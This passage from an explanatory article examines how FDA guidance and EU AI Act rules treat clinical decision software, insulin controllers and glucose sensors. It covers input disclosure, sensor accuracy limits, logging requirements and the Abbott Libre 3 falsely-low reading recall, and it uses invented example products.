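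### Whether the clinician can check the recommendation

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends disclosures that resemble an input specification. The software or its labelling should identify the required inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need. It should also describe how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used. For each patient, the output should show which values are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The FDA also warns against overloading the clinician and suggests putting the most important information first.

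The guidance gives an example of a program without such disclosures. It reads a patient's chart, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers the program a device because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the chart, how independent the test data were or which variables influenced the list.

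Software for urgent decisions can count as a device even if its disclosures are perfect, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for its recommendations and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, even if the alarm reads only ordinary chart information. The hospital alerts that used antibiotic orders as inputs fit this description.

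Two invented products show how the conditions work together. RenewalGuide helps a doctor with requests to renew lisinopril. It reads the latest potassium and kidney results and the medicine list from the chart, compares them against a guideline with a stated date, and offers the doctor a choice of renewing the prescription, repeating the blood test first, or changing the drug. It displays each result with its age and flags missing tests. PotassiumWatch checks the electrical tracing from a patch on a hospital patient's chest for changes that high potassium can cause, and sounds an alarm for the nurse if it finds them.

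| Condition | RenewalGuide | PotassiumWatch |
|---|---|---|
| No image, signal or pattern | Met: single results from the chart | Failed: analyzes a heart tracing |
| Medical information | Met | Failed: the tracing is a signal |
| Supports a professional's decision | Met: offers options | Failed: gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Basis open to review | Met: shows inputs, ages and guideline | Failed: no time to check |
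| Likely status | Not a device | Device |

RenewalGuide is fairly clearly not a device, because the FDA's examples of unregulated software include a similar program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. But small changes could make it one. If RenewalGuide hid its inputs, it would have the same fault as the mammogram program. If it advised patients directly, it would no longer be supporting a professional. Nor would software that renews prescriptions on its own, as planned for later phases of Utah's pilot.

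A version that only displayed "renew" would be a harder case. The FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Renewing was not the only appropriate option for the woman with a potassium of 5.8, but RenewalGuide couldn't detect that if it had read only the 4.4. Both its advice and its regulatory position would therefore depend on the missing result.

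### Information on the screen but not in a log

The guidance recommends giving the doctor good information at the moment of the decision, but it doesn't recommend storing that information. RenewalGuide could display a 30-day-old potassium result, note that a newer sample was in the laboratory, and discard both facts once the doctor clicked "renew". A reviewer couldn't then tell whether the doctor had ignored a clear warning or the software had never displayed one.

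The FDA wouldn't check RenewalGuide's disclosures before sale either, because RenewalGuide wouldn't be a device. A vendor still has a reason to disclose inputs, because hiding them could bring the product under regulation. That incentive matters more now that the government has dropped the disclosures it required from EHR vendors. PotassiumWatch would be regulated as a device, but whether it had to log decisions would depend on the requirements for its type of device.

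The statute also excludes administrative software, including tools for "determination of health benefit eligibility". Insurers could try to claim this exclusion for some of their coverage software, which would leave it to laws like California's. The govinfo text allows the health department to bring a clinical decision support function back under device regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, after publishing its evidence and allowing at least 30 days for comment. That power does not cover administrative software.

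### Which sensors an insulin controller may use

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, while too little lets it rise. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program called a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Nobody approves each dose, so the quality of the sensor's data matters more than it does for a recommendation that a doctor will read.

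The FDA created separate classes for glucose sensors, insulin pumps and automated glycemic controllers between 2018 and 2019, so that companies could combine products from different makers. The first members were a Dexcom sensor, a Tandem pump and Tandem's Control-IQ controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) restricts a controller to glucose data from sensors cleared under the sensor rule, and to pumps cleared under the pump rule, unless the agency accepts an alternative.

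For a cleared sensor to be a permitted input, the controller's maker must also set performance specifications for connected devices and name the sensor as compatible in its labelling. One category of cleared sensors is not intended for automated insulin dosing, according to the FDA's product database.

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the accuracy limits. In a clinical study, the maker compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

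| Sensor reading | Allowed difference from the blood value | Share of readings that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | More than 70% |
| Above 180 | 15% | More than 80% |
| Any | 20% | More than 87% |

The observed share has to be higher than the table suggests, because the limit applies to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If 90% of readings in a study are within 20% of the blood value, the lower bound is roughly

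0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of independent readings. It exceeds 0.87 only with at least 271 of them. Readings from the same person resemble each other, so a real study needs more.

A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, and about 37 of them could be off by more than 20% without breaking the last limit. Further requirements deal with the worst errors. No sensor reading in the study may be below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180 mg/dL, and almost all readings must be within about 40% of the blood value, or within 40 mg/dL in the low range.

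The rules also cover sensor age and missing data. A sensor must have measures that prevent its use beyond its wear period, and its data may not have gaps that would stop a connected device from working as intended. If the connection fails, the system must keep treatment safe. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) gives the example of a pump that returns to a safe, preprogrammed rate.

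This input specification is far stricter than the one in Utah's contract. It is also easier to write, because glucose is a single number that a laboratory can measure independently. Regulators would struggle to set a similar percentage for a patient's account of her symptoms or an AI-written visit note.

### What the pump and controller must store

Both devices must keep critical events for "an adequate period", which the rules don't define. The minimum lists are as follows:

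| Event | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and confirmations | Yes | Yes |
| Every drug delivery | No | Yes |
| Malfunctions | Its own and those that connected devices report | Its own |
| Alarms, alerts and acknowledgements | Yes | Yes |
| Connections made and lost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose reading behind a dose | No | No |

The lists reflect one of the risks the FDA identifies for the pump, which is harm from the "inability to determine source of dosing error" when several devices work together. Suppose a controller commands 2.0 units of insulin at 03:00, but the pump delivers nothing. If both logs show a lost connection at 02:58, the link failed. If the pump confirmed the command and then reported a blockage, the fault was in the pump. Makers have to show that this logging works. A clearance summary published by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reports that the maker of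 the 780G pump tested its logging of timestamped critical events.

A reviewer who wants to know why the controller commanded 2.0 units needs the glucose reading, but the minimum lists omit it. Many products store readings anyway, because patients and doctors use graphs of them. The reviewer may also need the controller's software version and settings, such as the person's target glucose, but neither is on the lists.

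Most of the human review happens before the device reaches patients. The maker has to supply clinical data, test whether people can use the device safely, and plan how to train them. The FDA can also require data collection after launch to look for rare harms. A clinician couldn't check each dosing decision, because there can be up to 288 a day for each person.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

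A trusted type of sensor can still supply bad data. As part of a correction, Abbott warned distributors, providers and patients on 24 November 2025 that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the problem affected about 3 million sensors distributed in the United States and that Abbott traced it to a single production line.

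An early FDA alert reported that Abbott had associated 736 serious injuries and seven deaths with the glucose sensor problem by 14 November. By 7 January 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860 and the number of deaths was still seven, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. All the deaths occurred outside the United States. Abbott put the number of US injuries at about 60, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

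That is roughly one reported US injury for every 50,000 affected sensors. The true rate could be higher, because people may not connect an injury with a sensor or report it. It could also be lower, because a report doesn't prove the sensor caused the harm. Dividing the worldwide total of 860 by the 3 million US sensors would overstate the US rate, because most of those injuries happened elsewhere.

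The FDA describes how people can be harmed when they respond to a false low glucose reading by eating extra carbohydrates or skipping insulin, which raises their true glucose. It isn't clear how many of the injured people used automatic dosing, but some automated systems work with the Libre 3 Plus, and a controller could also withhold insulin in response to a false low.

Take an invented man who is asleep at 02:00 with a true glucose of 190. His sensor reports 65, so the controller stops his insulin. By 06:00 his true glucose is 310 and he feels ill. The sensor was of a permitted type, within its wear period and connected, and it had reported no malfunction. A reviewer could work out the cause from different records:

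| Record | What it shows | On the minimum lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Command to stop insulin at 02:00, with the pump's confirmation | The pump did as the controller commanded | Yes |
| Low-glucose alert | The controller was responding to a low reading | Yes |
| Sensor reading of 65 | The exact value behind the command | No |
| Finger-prick result of 310 at 06:10 | The sensor was probably wrong | No |
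| Sensor's serial number | The sensor belonged to the faulty batch | No |

The log would show that the pump, and perhaps the controller, wasn't at fault, but it couldn't prove that the sensor had failed. The finger-prick test is done outside the system, and nobody does it if the man is asleep or trusts his sensor. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* advises people to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but they can follow that advice only if they are awake and notice a mismatch.

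If each dosing record included its sensor's serial number, a manufacturer could find the doses based on faulty sensors and warn those users first. Similarly, a hospital that discovered its laboratory had reported wrong potassium results for a week would need to find every AI decision that used one of those results.

Clearance couldn't have caught this fault, because the accuracy study tests sensors before the product goes on sale, and a production line can go wrong years later. The sensor rule does require controls during manufacturing and at release to keep products within specification. Abbott says it has found and resolved the cause. A false high would be an even more direct danger with automatic dosing, because the controller could give insulin to someone who doesn't need it. The FDA put a separate recall of Libre 3 sensors with falsely high readings, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM)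 Sensor Recall*, in its most serious category.

### The objections about vagueness and cost

None of these rules guarantees that a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision, although each requires or recommends some of the necessary information:

| Information | AI Act, clinical systems | FDA guidance, unregulated decision support | Insulin rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | In the instructions, where appropriate | Explained to the clinician, with quality requirements | Cleared sensors that meet numerical limits |
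| Value read | Not listed | Identified to the clinician, no storage required | Not listed |
| Missing data | Not listed | Flagged to the clinician, no storage required | Lost connections stored |
| Output | Not listed | Shown to the clinician, no storage required | Commands stored |
| Human review | Oversight must be possible | Clinician decides each time | Acknowledged alarms stored; no review of each dose |
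| How long to keep logs | At least six months | No period | "Adequate period" |

The AI Act's vagueness is defensible because Article 12 has to cover recruitment software as well as scan readers, and a detailed list for all of them would be too long for some products and incomplete for others. The FDA was able to be specific about insulin controllers because they all do much the same job. Regulators could combine the two approaches by keeping a general duty to log and adding a short list for each clinical task. For prescription renewals, the list could be the main fields of a decision record plus any tests in progress.

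A longer list would cost more, especially for small companies. Makers already have a lot of text to read. Lohachab and colleagues found 137 paragraphs in the AI Act and 164 in the EU's medical device regulation with words such as "shall", "must", "should" or "may". Many don't apply to any given product, but someone has to work out which ones do. In the United States, the FDA's commissioner presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington.

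Published figures on what Article 12 will cost a maker of clinical AI are hard to find. Most of the cost will probably be staff time for testing the log and answering requests from hospitals and regulators. Hospitals will have costs too, particularly if they use dozens of systems with different log formats.

These costs depend partly on when a vendor adds logging. A vendor that is still designing its product can have the software save each input as it arrives. Adding this later may mean changing how the product connects to every customer's EHR and retesting those connections. The postponement to 2028 gives vendors time to build good logs, but it also allows them to sell systems without such logs until then, and those systems would be expensive to change.
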